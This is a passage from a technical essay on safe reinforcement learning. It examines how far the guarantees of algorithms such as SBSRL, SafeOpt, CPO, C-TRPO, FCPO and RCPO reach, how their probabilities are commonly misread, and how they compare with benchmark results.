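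- **A known bound on model error.** The user must supply the number B in advance. It limits the difference between f* and the initial model in a particular norm, which measures both how large and how rough the difference is.
- **A safe starting point.** At least one policy must meet the limit with room to spare under every function that B initially allows. In practice this takes a good simulator or a stock of earlier data.

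### The theorem and the race car

Vignola and colleagues first tested SBSRL on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, with Gaussian process models. A version that enforced the constraint only for the model's best guess broke the limit in both tasks, while SBSRL stayed within it. This is good evidence that checking several models helps. But the experiments differ from the theorem in that they used 30 samples, replaced the hard constraint with a fixed penalty, and drew each transition separately, which the theory does not cover, instead of drawing whole functions.

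The SBSRL paper also compares three ways of drawing the samples, and here it reports the worst of five evaluation trajectories as well as the average. The worst-trajectory results are evidence about single trajectories, which the theorem does not address. Two of the methods, including the one that follows the theory most closely, had no violations. The third had a small violation in the cart task, with a mean of 0.0254 and a standard deviation of 0.0568 over five seeds. These figures are consistent with four seeds having no violation and the fifth exceeding the limit by about 0.13.

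One test used a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a target behind an obstacle made of tyres. A computer steered it 60 times a second. Because of delays in the controls and the motion tracking, the algorithm needed several past measurements at each step, which brought the input to 45 dimensions. Gaussian processes (GPs) are slow with so much data, so Vignola and colleagues used an ensemble of five neural networks instead. They state that this version "does not inherit the GP theorems". An ensemble doesn't guarantee that any of its networks is close to the true dynamics.

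The cost in this test was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, and the limit was 15. Vignola and colleagues chose that value to allow light contact with the tyres while penalising heavy crashes. The car began with a model trained on 25,000 real transitions from a safe but mediocre policy, then learned for 75 episodes. They repeated the experiment with three seeds.

The SBSRL paper reports that the method improved on the starting policy's reward and "maintains safety at all times". A version that used the ensemble's average prediction had higher costs during training. The plots show the mean cost over three seeds with its standard error. If two runs had a cost of 0 in some episode and the third had a cost of 40, the mean would be about 13, which is under the limit of 15. There is no sign that this happened, but the plots can't rule it out. Even a run that stayed under 15 could include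 some bumps and still count as safe.

The experiment is still worthwhile, because learning on real hardware is difficult and the comparison with the simpler version is informative. It is evidence that the method works on this car, but the probability 1 − 2δ doesn't apply to it. Vignola and colleagues name constraints on each state as future work.

### What δ covers

For both algorithms, δ measures the risk that the agent learns from misleading information. For OptPess-LP, Liu and colleagues define a "good event" in which all the estimates stay within their radii for every state, action, step and episode. They prove that this event has a probability of at least 1 − δ and that it implies zero constraint violation. If the event doesn't occur, the theorem doesn't bound the violations, so one policy might slightly exceed the limit in one episode, or every policy might exceed it by a lot.

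So δ is not the share of bad episodes. When the agent uses policy B throughout, the risk that a policy exceeds the limit is zero, but 2.5% of episodes are still disasters.

Some papers do use a probability to describe the trajectories themselves, and it helps to check which probability they mean. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) aims to ensure that "system trajectories remain within predefined safe regions" during both training and deployment. Its formal condition requires that, at each moment up to a time horizon, the system is in the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε. This is closer to what most people mean by safety than a limit on total expected cost, because it concerns where the system is.

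But a high probability of safety at each moment is a weaker guarantee than a high probability of safety over the whole trajectory. For example, a robot might patrol a loop from a random starting point, with 5% of the loop unsafe. At any given moment, it is in the safe part with probability 0.95, so it meets the condition with ε = 0.05 even though it enters the unsafe part on every lap.

A second mistake is to treat high probability as certainty. Suppose a company trains 20 robots separately, each with its own data, using OptPess-LP with δ = 0.05. Each run then has at most a 5% chance of failure. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is at most 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With SBSRL and the same δ, each run can fail with probability up to 2δ = 0.10, which raises that upper bound to about 88%.

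How the company trains its robots matters. If it trains one policy and copies it to all 20 robots, there is only one learning run, and the chance of failure remains 5%. But the failures are then shared, and all 20 robots may have a policy that exceeds the limit. Continuing a single run for longer doesn't use up the guarantee in the same way, because both theorems cover all the episodes of a run at once. (For OptPess-LP, the user has to fix the number of episodes in advance.)

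In theory, δ is easy to reduce. To have a 95% chance that all 20 runs succeed, the company could set δ = 0.0025 for each. In the small OptPess-LP example above, this change lengthens the initial phase by only about 11%, because δ appears inside a logarithm. For SBSRL, the same change doubles the number of samples.

A smaller δ cannot make the assumptions true. The theorem gives the probability of success under the assumed model. If an engineer is 80% confident that the assumptions hold and δ is 0.01, the theorem supports about 79% confidence in the result. Cutting δ to one in a million raises that to only about 80%.

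### When practitioners guess the confidence constant

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined what happens when one of these assumptions fails. They studied SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm for tuning a system, such as a drone's controller, by trial and error while avoiding dangerous settings. Each setting x has an unknown performance f(x) and is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. SafeOpt starts from a setting known to be safe and expands outwards. Its theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting.

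This is a different task from learning a policy step by step, but the mathematics overlaps. SafeOpt also uses a Gaussian process, and SBSRL's confidence bands come from an extension of the theorem that researchers most often use to analyse SafeOpt. The band at x is μ(x) ± βσ(x), where μ is the best guess and σ is its standard deviation. In that theorem, the multiplier is

β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))),

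where B is an upper bound on the norm of f, R describes the noise and γ measures how much the data could reveal about f.

People rarely used this formula. According to Fiedler and colleagues, it is often so cautious that the algorithm can't explore, and they knew of no implementation before their own that used a theoretically valid value. Programmers instead chose a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which extends SafeOpt to several constraints and applies it to robots, illustrates the algorithm with a band of two standard deviations.

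A band of two standard deviations on either side of the mean contains a normally distributed quantity about 95% of the time, but SafeOpt needs the band to contain f at every setting and after every measurement, which is a much stronger requirement. The 95% also doesn't carry over to f, because f is a fixed function and the Gaussian process describes random ones.

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the bands alone. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the formula gives a β of more than 10. For each function they created 10,000 noisy data sets and checked whether the band with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average it failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, but the number varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. According to the description of the experiment, the data came from only a quarter of the interval on which they checked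 the band, so some of the failures may have occurred where there were no measurements, at settings SafeOpt would be unlikely to try.

The next experiment is more telling, because they ran SafeOpt itself. With β = 2, it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one function. Their text introduces this simply as a randomly generated function, but their table of results gives the same figure as the worst of 100 functions. Averaged over all of them, the rate was 3.95%. The table also shows what happened when they used a valid formula for β with different values of B, the correct one being 10:

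| Version | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average of 100 functions | Unsafe runs, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% |

The theorem bounds the failure rate by δ for each function that satisfies its assumptions. An average failure rate of 3.95% therefore doesn't show that β = 2 is good enough for an engineer who wants δ = 0.05. The engineer has only one function, which could be the worst one, with a failure rate of 28.62%.

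The second row shows how the guarantee for δ depends on the assumptions. Fiedler and colleagues set δ = 0.01 and used the theoretical formula, but gave the algorithm an incorrect upper bound of 2.5 on the norm. On the worst function, the failure rate was 13 times the nominal 1%. With the correct norm there were no unsafe runs, but 30% of runs never started. Doubling the bound as a precaution raised that share to 68%.

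So an engineer has to get B roughly right, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that this is currently impossible. They reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer calculate a value for B from ordinary engineering knowledge. The engineer can't find a good value by experiment either, because SafeOpt is meant for situations where even the first trial must be safe.

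They acknowledge that SafeOpt has worked well on real robots with a constant such as 2, and that if a crash merely spoils a trial, a few crashes may be acceptable in exchange for faster learning. They object to using a guessed constant while relying on the theorem. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) states more carefully that SafeOpt avoids violations "under the condition that the confidence estimates hold".

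Their own alternative, LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. It asks the user for a limit L on how fast f can change and a limit E on the measurement error. After measuring y at a setting x, it accepts a new setting x′ only if

y − E − L·distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

The true performance at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L times the distance from x to x′. So x′ must be safe, with no δ. This guarantee is worst-case if the assumed limits hold, and engineers can often judge such limits from physics. But normally distributed noise has no upper limit E, and in the experiments Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the function itself, which a real user couldn't do.

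Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) restated these findings for control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* and reached the same conclusion about the norm. Brogat-Motte and colleagues, whose method also needs such bounds, instead consider knowledge of the norm a "reasonable minimal assumption" and suggest overestimating it when in doubt, although this slows exploration. The SafeOpt figures for B = 20 suggest that the slowdown can be severe, since most runs did not explore at all.

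Other researchers no longer aim for zero violations and instead let the user choose an acceptable rate, so the user at least knows to expect some. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), SafeOpt exceeded its target rate of zero, while the proposed method stayed within every target the experimenters set. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a variant of SafeOpt that returns to the standard treatment when a new option looks too risky. The variant also kept violations below the permitted rate in tests.

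Overestimating B is even less practical in SBSRL. In the example with two state dimensions and δ = 0.05, raising B from 3 to 6 increases the required number of samples from about 24,000 to more than 10¹⁶.

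## Constraint satisfaction throughout training: Constrained Policy Optimization

OptPess-LP needs a finite list of states, and SBSRL needs a model of how the environment works. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed CPO, an algorithm that needs neither. CPO trains neural networks to control simulated robots, and its guarantee applies to each new policy during training.

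Achiam and colleagues state that guarantee more strongly in some parts of the paper than in others. In the abstract, they claim "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", where an iteration is one policy update. In the related-work section, they write that CPO "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", without the "near". In the closing discussion, they return to "approximately satisfying constraints". Their theorem supports the weaker wording, and even then the permitted excess can be several times the limit.

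Later writers have mostly repeated the stronger version. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes CPO as solving an optimisation problem at each update "to enforce constraints throughout training". A reader's online notes on the CPO paper, also titled *Constrained Policy Optimization*, repeat the phrase about guaranteed satisfaction. The notes describe the constrained cost in words as an expected discounted return, but their formula, Σₜ γᵗC(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), omits the paper's expectation sign. The formula alone gives the cost of a single trajectory, so someone who read only the formula could think that CPO keeps every trajectory under the limit.

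Other summaries are more careful. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as imposing a local constraint on the expected cost. *CAPSULE* (2026), which proposes a different approach to safety, states that CPO "enforces safety constraints" but adds in the same section that CPO and similar methods are safe only in expectation and may violate the constraints.

### Predicting the cost of a policy before using it

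CPO collects data with its current policy π_k and uses that data to choose the next policy, π_{k+1}. This is difficult because CPO must estimate the new policy's cost from the old policy's data.

The calculation starts from the cost advantage, A(s, a). This is the extra expected future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy from the start. For any old policy π and new policy π′, the difference in expected discounted cost is exactly

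J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where both the states and the actions in the average come from π′. The agent has no data on which states π′ visits, so CPO uses the states that π visited instead. The result is an estimate, or surrogate, of the new policy's cost. It is accurate if the two policies visit much the same states.

The next step is to limit the error from this swap. Two policies that choose different actions will drift into different states, and the drift can build up over a long trajectory. Achiam and colleagues measure the difference in actions by the total variation distance, D_TV, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. They prove that the total difference in how often the policies visit each state is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average D_TV. Let ε be the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative,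 that the new policy's actions have in any state. Then

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + 2γε·E[D_TV] / (1 − γ)²,

where the averages now run over states from the old policy.

CPO builds on an earlier algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which keeps each new policy close to the old one by limiting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them instead of D_TV. A standard inequality guarantees that D_TV is at most √(KL/2). Because an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, the average D_TV is also at most the square root of half the average KL divergence.

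The CPO update picks the policy with the highest predicted reward, subject to two conditions. The surrogate cost, which is the first two terms on the right-hand side above, must be at most d, and the average KL divergence must be at most δ. The average D_TV is then at most √(δ/2). Multiplying by the 2 in the error term gives √(2δ), so

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)².

This is the bound in the paper's Proposition 2.

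Here δ is a step size, the largest average KL divergence allowed in one update, whereas for OptPess-LP and SBSRL it was the probability that learning goes wrong. Setting δ = 0.01 means that the average D_TV between the old and new policies is at most about 0.07, not that any result holds with 99% confidence. Proposition 2 contains no probability of failure, because it assumes that every expected value the algorithm uses is exact.

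The proposition's title refers to "worst-case constraint violation", which is also easy to misread. "Worst-case" describes the error from using the old policy's states. The inequality still limits J_C, which is an average over trajectories. With γ = 0.99, discounting caps the cost of each trajectory at 100, so a limit of 25 allows a quarter of trajectories to be unsafe at every step, ten times policy B's share.

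### An excess of 140 over a limit of 25

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is

√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.01² ≈ 140.

This value of ε is modest. Letting the new policy choose one action and then returning to the old policy changes the expected future cost by at most a tenth of an unsafe step in any state. Yet under a limit of 25, the theorem guarantees only that the new policy's expected cost is at most about 165. If an unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so for these values even an agent that is unsafe at every step would satisfy the bound.

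The bound is even looser under the settings in the paper's experiments, where Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995, δ = 0.01 and limits between 0.1 and 10. If ε were again 0.1, the permitted excess would be about 563. In the task with the limit of 0.1, a simulated robot spends 15 steps collecting apples and avoiding bombs on a map with only eight bombs.

Smaller steps tighten the bound, but the excess is proportional to √δ, so with ε fixed, cutting the excess from 140 to 1 would take a step size δ about 20,000 times smaller. In practice ε also shrinks as the two policies become more alike, which tightens the bound further. But a user can't measure ε directly from the data, since it is a maximum over all states, including ones the agent has never visited. The bound is therefore more useful as a reason to keep updates small than as a number engineers can rely on.

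The paper also contains an update that would justify the stronger wording, at least for averages. It requires the surrogate cost plus the largest possible error to be at most d. If the first policy meets the limit, every later one does too. Achiam and colleagues didn't adopt this version because its steps might be very small when γ is close to 1. They replaced the error term with the fixed step size δ, which allows larger steps. This replacement is the reason for the word "near" in the abstract.

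That choice also means that Proposition 2 doesn't cover a whole training run, even with perfect knowledge of every average. The proposition assumes that the update has a solution, but under its bound one update can leave the expected cost well above d. There may then be no policy within the allowed distance whose surrogate cost is at most d, in which case the proposition doesn't cover the next update.

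### What the code does instead

Solving the CPO update exactly is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so the implemented algorithm approximates it:

- **A linearised constraint.** The code replaces the surrogate cost with a straight-line approximation around the current parameters θ_k. The condition becomes c + bᵀ(θ − θ_k) ≤ 0, where c is the current policy's expected cost minus the limit and b is the gradient of the cost. A quadratic approximation takes the place of the KL divergence.
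- **Sampled estimates.** The algorithm estimates c, b and the other quantities from a batch of 50,000 or 100,000 steps. It then shortens the proposed step until the new policy meets the constraints according to those same estimates.
- **A recovery step.** When the approximate problem has no solution, the algorithm ignores the reward and changes the policy only to reduce its cost.

Proposition 2 doesn't cover any of this. For example, if a batch underestimates the current policy's cost by 5, the algorithm can accept a policy whose true surrogate cost is 30 when the limit is 25. Shortening the step doesn't help, because the check uses the same faulty estimate. In the higher-dimensional environments, Achiam and colleagues found that one setting of their advantage estimator greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient, which led the algorithm to take unsafe steps. They found a better setting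 by trying several values.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* presents CPO as an approximation to the update with the guarantee, and recommends a safety margin called cost shaping. Cost shaping adds to the cost of each step a learned prediction of the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. The algorithm then limits this larger total. *ProSh* (2025) states that CPO and related methods give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training.

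SB-TRPO has the same problem, because its theorem also concerns an idealised update. Wagner and colleagues regard the problem as common to all trust-region methods. They measured the errors by comparing the predicted changes in reward, cost and KL divergence with the actual ones. Their approximation overestimated the KL divergence, so the steps were smaller than they needed to be. Users can see from these measurements how far the code's update is from the idealised one, although the theorem still doesn't cover the code.

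In the original experiments, Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or collect apples and avoid bombs. The average cost quickly settled near the limit, while a Lagrangian method with similar policy updates often exceeded it or overcorrected. CPO came close to satisfying the constraints even without cost shaping, and closer with it. But the learning curves are averages over five or ten seeds, and in all but one task the main comparison plots the shaped cost instead of the true one. The results are therefore evidence about average costs, which are also what the constraint limits.

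### CPO in the Safety Gym tests

In 2019, Ray and colleagues tested CPO on the 18 constrained environments of OpenAI's Safety Gym. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, without discounting. They compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of TRPO and of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO. The table gives the excess over the limit at the end of training, averaged over environments and three seeds. A value of 1 equals the excess of ordinary PPO, which ignores the costs.

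| Environments | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.593 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Point (a simple robot in a plane) | 0.353 | 0.054 | 0.014 |
| Car | 0.361 | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| Doggo (a four-legged robot) | 1.065 | 0.021 | 0.019 |

In an environment where ordinary PPO averages 65 unsafe steps per episode, a score of 0.593 would mean about 49 unsafe steps, almost twice the limit. With Doggo, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than an unconstrained algorithm did.

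CPO's average costs were themselves above the limit, so this failure isn't just a matter of single trajectories differing from the average. A policy like B, with its occasional disastrous episodes, would have scored zero in this table because its average cost is exactly 25. The results contradict "enforce constraints throughout training" as a description of what the code achieved on these tasks, although they are consistent with Proposition 2, which allows a large excess and doesn't cover the code.

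Ray and colleagues attribute the result to approximation errors in CPO and infer that the Safety Gym environments are harder than those in earlier tests. They also acknowledge that the Lagrangian methods performed well, which contradicts the 2017 findings, even though Achiam co-wrote both papers.

In this comparison, Ray and colleagues tested CPO without cost shaping, a safety margin that had almost completely made up for the algorithm's approximation errors in the earlier experiments. They also tuned the settings by hand and caution that the results may not show any method at its best. The Lagrangian methods were safer but earned less reward. Over all 18 environments, CPO earned 78% of ordinary PPO's reward, TRPO-Lagrangian 33% and PPO-Lagrangian 24%. With Doggo, the two Lagrangian methods earned 5% and 0%, so they kept to the limit largely by failing to do the task.

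### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, make a similar promise for a newer algorithm, C-TRPO. The abstract describes trust regions that "contain only safe policies, guaranteeing constraint satisfaction throughout training". They define a safe policy as one whose expected discounted cost is within the limit.

CPO looks for a policy that is close to the current one and within the cost limit, whereas C-TRPO builds the limit into the measure of closeness. It adds a term to the KL divergence that grows without bound as the new policy's expected cost approaches the limit, so any policy at a finite distance from a safe policy is also safe. An algorithm that started from a safe policy and could compute this distance exactly would never choose a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit.

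But Milosevic and colleagues write that the exact update "cannot be computed". The distance depends on the new policy's expected cost, which the algorithm can't measure before running the policy, and even the current policy's cost is only an estimate. C-TRPO therefore predicts the new cost from the old policy's data, as CPO does. It also needs a recovery step for when a policy leaves the safe set. During recovery in the experiments, the agent worked only on reducing its cost until the estimated average fell to 80% of the limit.

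For C-TRPO's practical update, Milosevic and colleagues prove a bound like CPO's, with an error term that depends on the step size. They multiply expected costs by 1 − γ, so the two formulas aren't directly comparable. Their theorem on safety during training instead covers an idealised version, in which the policy changes continuously rather than in steps and the algorithm knows every gradient exactly. If this version starts with a safe policy, it stays within the safe set, given some conditions on how the parameters represent policies. They infer that C-TRPO would also stay there if its steps were small enough and its estimates accurate enough, but they don't analyse how it behaves with a finite number of samples.

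Their experiments cover eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five seeds each. They sum the expected excess over all the policies in a training run, so the total would be zero if every policy met its limit. C-TRPO's total was clearly lower than those of other high-reward algorithms, and its final policies met the limit while CPO's did not. Violations still occurred, mostly earlier in training. They accordingly write in the abstract that C-TRPO "reduces constraint violations", two sentences after the passage about the guarantee. In the conclusion, Milosevic and colleagues note that CMDPs constrain an average, which makes it harder to express safety for each trajectory or state.

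They describe CPO as guaranteeing constraint satisfaction "in the infinite sample limit". This slightly overstates the guarantee. Unlimited data would remove the sampling error, but the term √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)² would remain because it comes from the step size.

### Feasibility from an unsafe start

*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization* (FCPO) is for agents that don't begin with a safe policy. In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list "policy feasibility throughout training" among FCPO's key properties. A feasible policy is again one whose expected discounted cost is within the limit, so the phrase can't be taken literally for an agent that starts outside it.

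Their Theorem 3 supplies one. If the current policy meets the constraints, its reward improves without breaking them. If it doesn't, the amount of violation never increases. The theorem is about an idealised update that adds a penalty for exceeding the limit and allows for the largest possible prediction error. Sun and colleagues then drop that allowance because the steps might be very small, and limit the KL divergence instead. This is the same trade that Achiam and colleagues made in 2017, and it brings back the same error term. In the new bound, the expected cost is at most

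b + √(2ε)·γ·δ / (1 − γ)² − ξ,

where b is the limit and ξ is the predicted room below it, which is negative if the policy is predicted to exceed the limit. The letters have changed places since CPO: ε is now the step size, and δ is the largest average cost advantage.

As a second approximation, the code uses PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much, and it stops an update early if the KL divergence gets too large. The algorithm in the experiments therefore differs by two approximations from the one that Theorem 3 covers.

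Sun and colleagues trained each algorithm with one fixed seed and evaluated it with ten others. FCPO's mean cost was below the limit of 25 in six of eight tasks, and about 30 and 31 in the other two. CPO's mean cost was above the limit in four tasks, but one of those four entries has the same reward and cost as another algorithm's and may be a copying error.

In at least two of the six tasks where FCPO passes, the standard deviations imply that some individual results exceeded the cost limit of 25. In CarCircle, the mean cost was 16.11 with a standard deviation of 31.04. Assuming costs can't be negative, the standard deviation could have been only about 12 if every result had been at or below 25, so some must have been above it. The same calculation shows that some results exceeded the limit in PointCircle, where the mean was 13.70 and the standard deviation 23.15. The table counts both tasks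 as satisfying the constraint because its criterion is the mean.

### Limiting the share of bad trajectories

Another successor to CPO changes the quantity under the limit. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, want the total cost of a trajectory to exceed a limit ℓ with probability at most p. Their algorithm, Canary, replaces this condition with a stricter one that is easier to estimate. If μ is the mean cost and σ its standard deviation, μ must be at most ℓ, and

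(1/p − 1)·σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)².

With ℓ = 25, p = 0.05 and no discounting, policy A passes because it has exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode, so its standard deviation is zero. Policy B fails because its mean is already at the limit and its standard deviation is about 156. The test is cautious, since it rejects B even though only 2.5% of B's episodes exceed the limit and p would allow 5%. Unlike CPO's constraint, however, it accounts for the spread of costs.

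Tangri and Calliess report that Canary was the only method to satisfy the probability condition reliably in all of their test environments. The bound in their theorem still contains CPO's factor of 1/(1 − γ)², and they acknowledge that it becomes loose as γ approaches 1 and doesn't account for estimation error. They also state that no Canary update is guaranteed to produce a policy that meets the probability limit.

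## Safe only at convergence: Lagrangian methods

In the 2019 Safety Gym tests, the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO kept average costs much closer to the limit than CPO did, but their theoretical guarantees are weaker. CPO's analysis bounds the expected cost after each update, however loosely, while the usual theorem for a Lagrangian method covers only the result of unlimited training. Vignola and colleagues write that a group of CMDP algorithms, including Lagrangian ones, "ensure safety only at convergence". Even that can overstate the guarantee, because some theorems cover only the average of all the policies an algorithm has tried, not the final one.

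### The primal-dual update

A Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by subtracting cost from reward. For a weight λ ≥ 0, the agent maximises

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where J_R is the expected reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation". Each round of learning has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected cost, J_C.
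2. Change the policy to increase J_R − λJ_C (the primal step).
3. Change the weight to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a learning rate (the dual step).

In the example with two routes, suppose the fast route earns 100 more reward than the slow one and has 1,000 unsafe steps, with a limit of 25. The extra reward outweighs the penalty while the penalty weight λ is below 0.1. Suppose the agent always switches completely to the better route at the current weight. A round on the fast route raises the weight by 975η, and a round on the slow route lowers it by 25η, so it takes 39 safe rounds to undo one unsafe round. Learning settles into a cycle of one policy with an expected cost of 1,000 followed by 39 policies with a cost of zero. The expected cost averages exactly 25 over the cycle, although no single policy in it has that expected cost.

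A smaller learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks both changes in the same proportion. The best policy takes the fast route with probability 1/40. But even at the correct weight, λ = 0.1, the agent is indifferent between the routes, so it has no reason to choose that probability over any other.

### Why the cost swings around the limit

A neural network changes more gradually, so its cost tends to swing smoothly. The weight rises as long as the cost is above the limit, which pushes the cost down. The weight is therefore at its highest when the cost gets back to the limit, and this pushes the cost below it. The weight then declines until the cost has climbed back to the limit, and by then the weight is too low to stop the cost from overshooting again.

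Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The dual step adds up past errors, which makes it an integral controller, and a lag of a quarter of a cycle between error and response is typical of a badly tuned one. They build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, who treated learning as continuous and derived

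ẍ + Aẋ + α·g(x)·∇g = 0.

Here x stands for the policy's parameters, g(x) is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and α is the learning rate of the weight. The equation has the same form as the one for a mass on a spring, with the matrix A acting as friction. A comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. If A is positive definite, there is enough friction for the oscillations to die out, and the system settles at a solution that meets the constraint. But in the linear program from the first section, where the variables are visit frequencies, the reward and the cost are both linear and so have no curvature. A is therefore zero, and nothing damps the oscillations.

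Stooke and colleagues added friction by changing the dual step to

λ = max(0, K_P·(J_C − d) + K_I·(running sum of J_C − d) + K_D·(recent rise in J_C)).

The traditional method has only the integral term. The proportional term responds as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and disappears when the excess does. The derivative term raises the weight when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit.

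They tested this in Safety Gym, where the traditional method produced oscillations or a slow-settling overshoot in most environments. In DoggoButton1, a task for the four-legged robot, they trained agents with limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. With K_I = 0.01 and no proportional term, the number of unsafe steps oscillated at these limits. Setting K_P = 1 removed the oscillations and kept the reward high. In DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50, raising K_I alone also reduced the oscillations, but high values reduced the reward. With a proportional term, most of the oscillation was indistinguishable from noise for K_I above 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1, so a user could choose K_I from a thousandfold range.

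To compare methods, Stooke and colleagues added up the amounts by which each policy's expected cost exceeded the limit, without letting policies under the limit offset those over it. They estimated each expected cost from a batch of about 13,000 steps, or roughly 13 episodes. Their measure therefore counts swings above the limit from one policy to the next, but it misses a disastrous episode if the rest of the batch is safe enough to keep the average within the limit.

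*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* describes instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single weight. Its method uses a neural network to give each state its own weight, which can make the oscillation worse, for example by penalising safe areas near a hazard too heavily. To counter this, the method adds a term that reacts immediately to violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances during learning and compensates for them, with the traditional and PID updates as special cases. It reports less oscillation in simulation and leaves real robots for future work. Smaller oscillations mean fewer violations during training, but they don't prove that the final policy meets the limit.

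### "Almost surely" in Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) introduced a Lagrangian method called RCPO in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. They write that it "converges almost surely, under mild assumptions, to a constraint satisfying solution". Someone who shortens this to "almost surely satisfies the constraints" will probably mistake it for the almost-sure guarantee from the first section, which covers single trajectories.

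In the original sentence, however, "almost surely" modifies "converges", and the probability is over the random data in an infinitely long training run. A "constraint satisfying solution" is a policy with J_C ≤ d, where J_C is an expected value. The theorem would therefore hold even if every training run converged to policy B, which is unsafe from beginning to end in one episode out of forty.

In one experiment by Tessler and colleagues, a simulated Mars rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks, and a crash ends the episode. The constraint limits the probability of a crash, which is the expected value of a cost of 1 per crash, to 1% in one version and 50% in another. They evaluated the agent over 1,024 episodes at a time. A policy exactly at its limit satisfies the constraint, but in such a test it would crash about ten times at the 1% limit and about 512 times at the 50% limit.

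RCPO learns three things at different speeds. The fastest is the critic, a network that predicts future reward minus weighted cost. The policy changes more slowly, and the weight λ slowest of all. If η₁(k) is the step size for the weight in round k and η₂(k) the step size for the policy, the theorem requires

Σ η₁(k) = Σ η₂(k) = ∞,  Σ (η₁(k)² + η₂(k)²) < ∞,  η₁(k)/η₂(k) → 0.

The infinite sums let the policy and the weight move as far as they need to. The finite sum of squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. The last condition makes the weight change so slowly that the policy has, in effect, finished adapting to the current weight before the weight changes. For example, η₁ = 1/k and η₂ = 1/k^0.6 meet all three conditions. Stooke and colleagues point out that when the weight changes slowly, the agent may go through many policies that violate the constraint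 before the penalty takes full effect.

The theorem also assumes that every local minimum of the cost is within the limit. A local minimum is a policy whose cost would rise with any small change, and an algorithm that follows gradients can get stuck at one. For RCPO, the assumption concerns the local minima of the discounted cost that the critic learns, which may differ from the cost in the constraint. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a limit on a robot's average torque, where the robot can always reduce its torque to zero. The assumption can fail when a robot starts in a mildly dangerous area and can leave only through a worse one. Any small shift towards leaving would raise its expected cost, so training could get stuck at a policy that exceeds the limit.

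Tessler and colleagues explain in an appendix that if the assumption fails, the algorithm still converges to a stationary point, but that point may violate the constraint, which then acts only as a penalty that discourages cost. Calling the assumption "mild" seems generous when the safety guarantee depends on it and engineers usually can't check it for a neural network.

They also trained six simulated robots for a million samples each, with average torque limited to 25%. These are the final values:

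| Robot | Torque without a penalty | Torque with RCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 24.0% |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 25.2% |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Ant | 36.7% | 15.2% |

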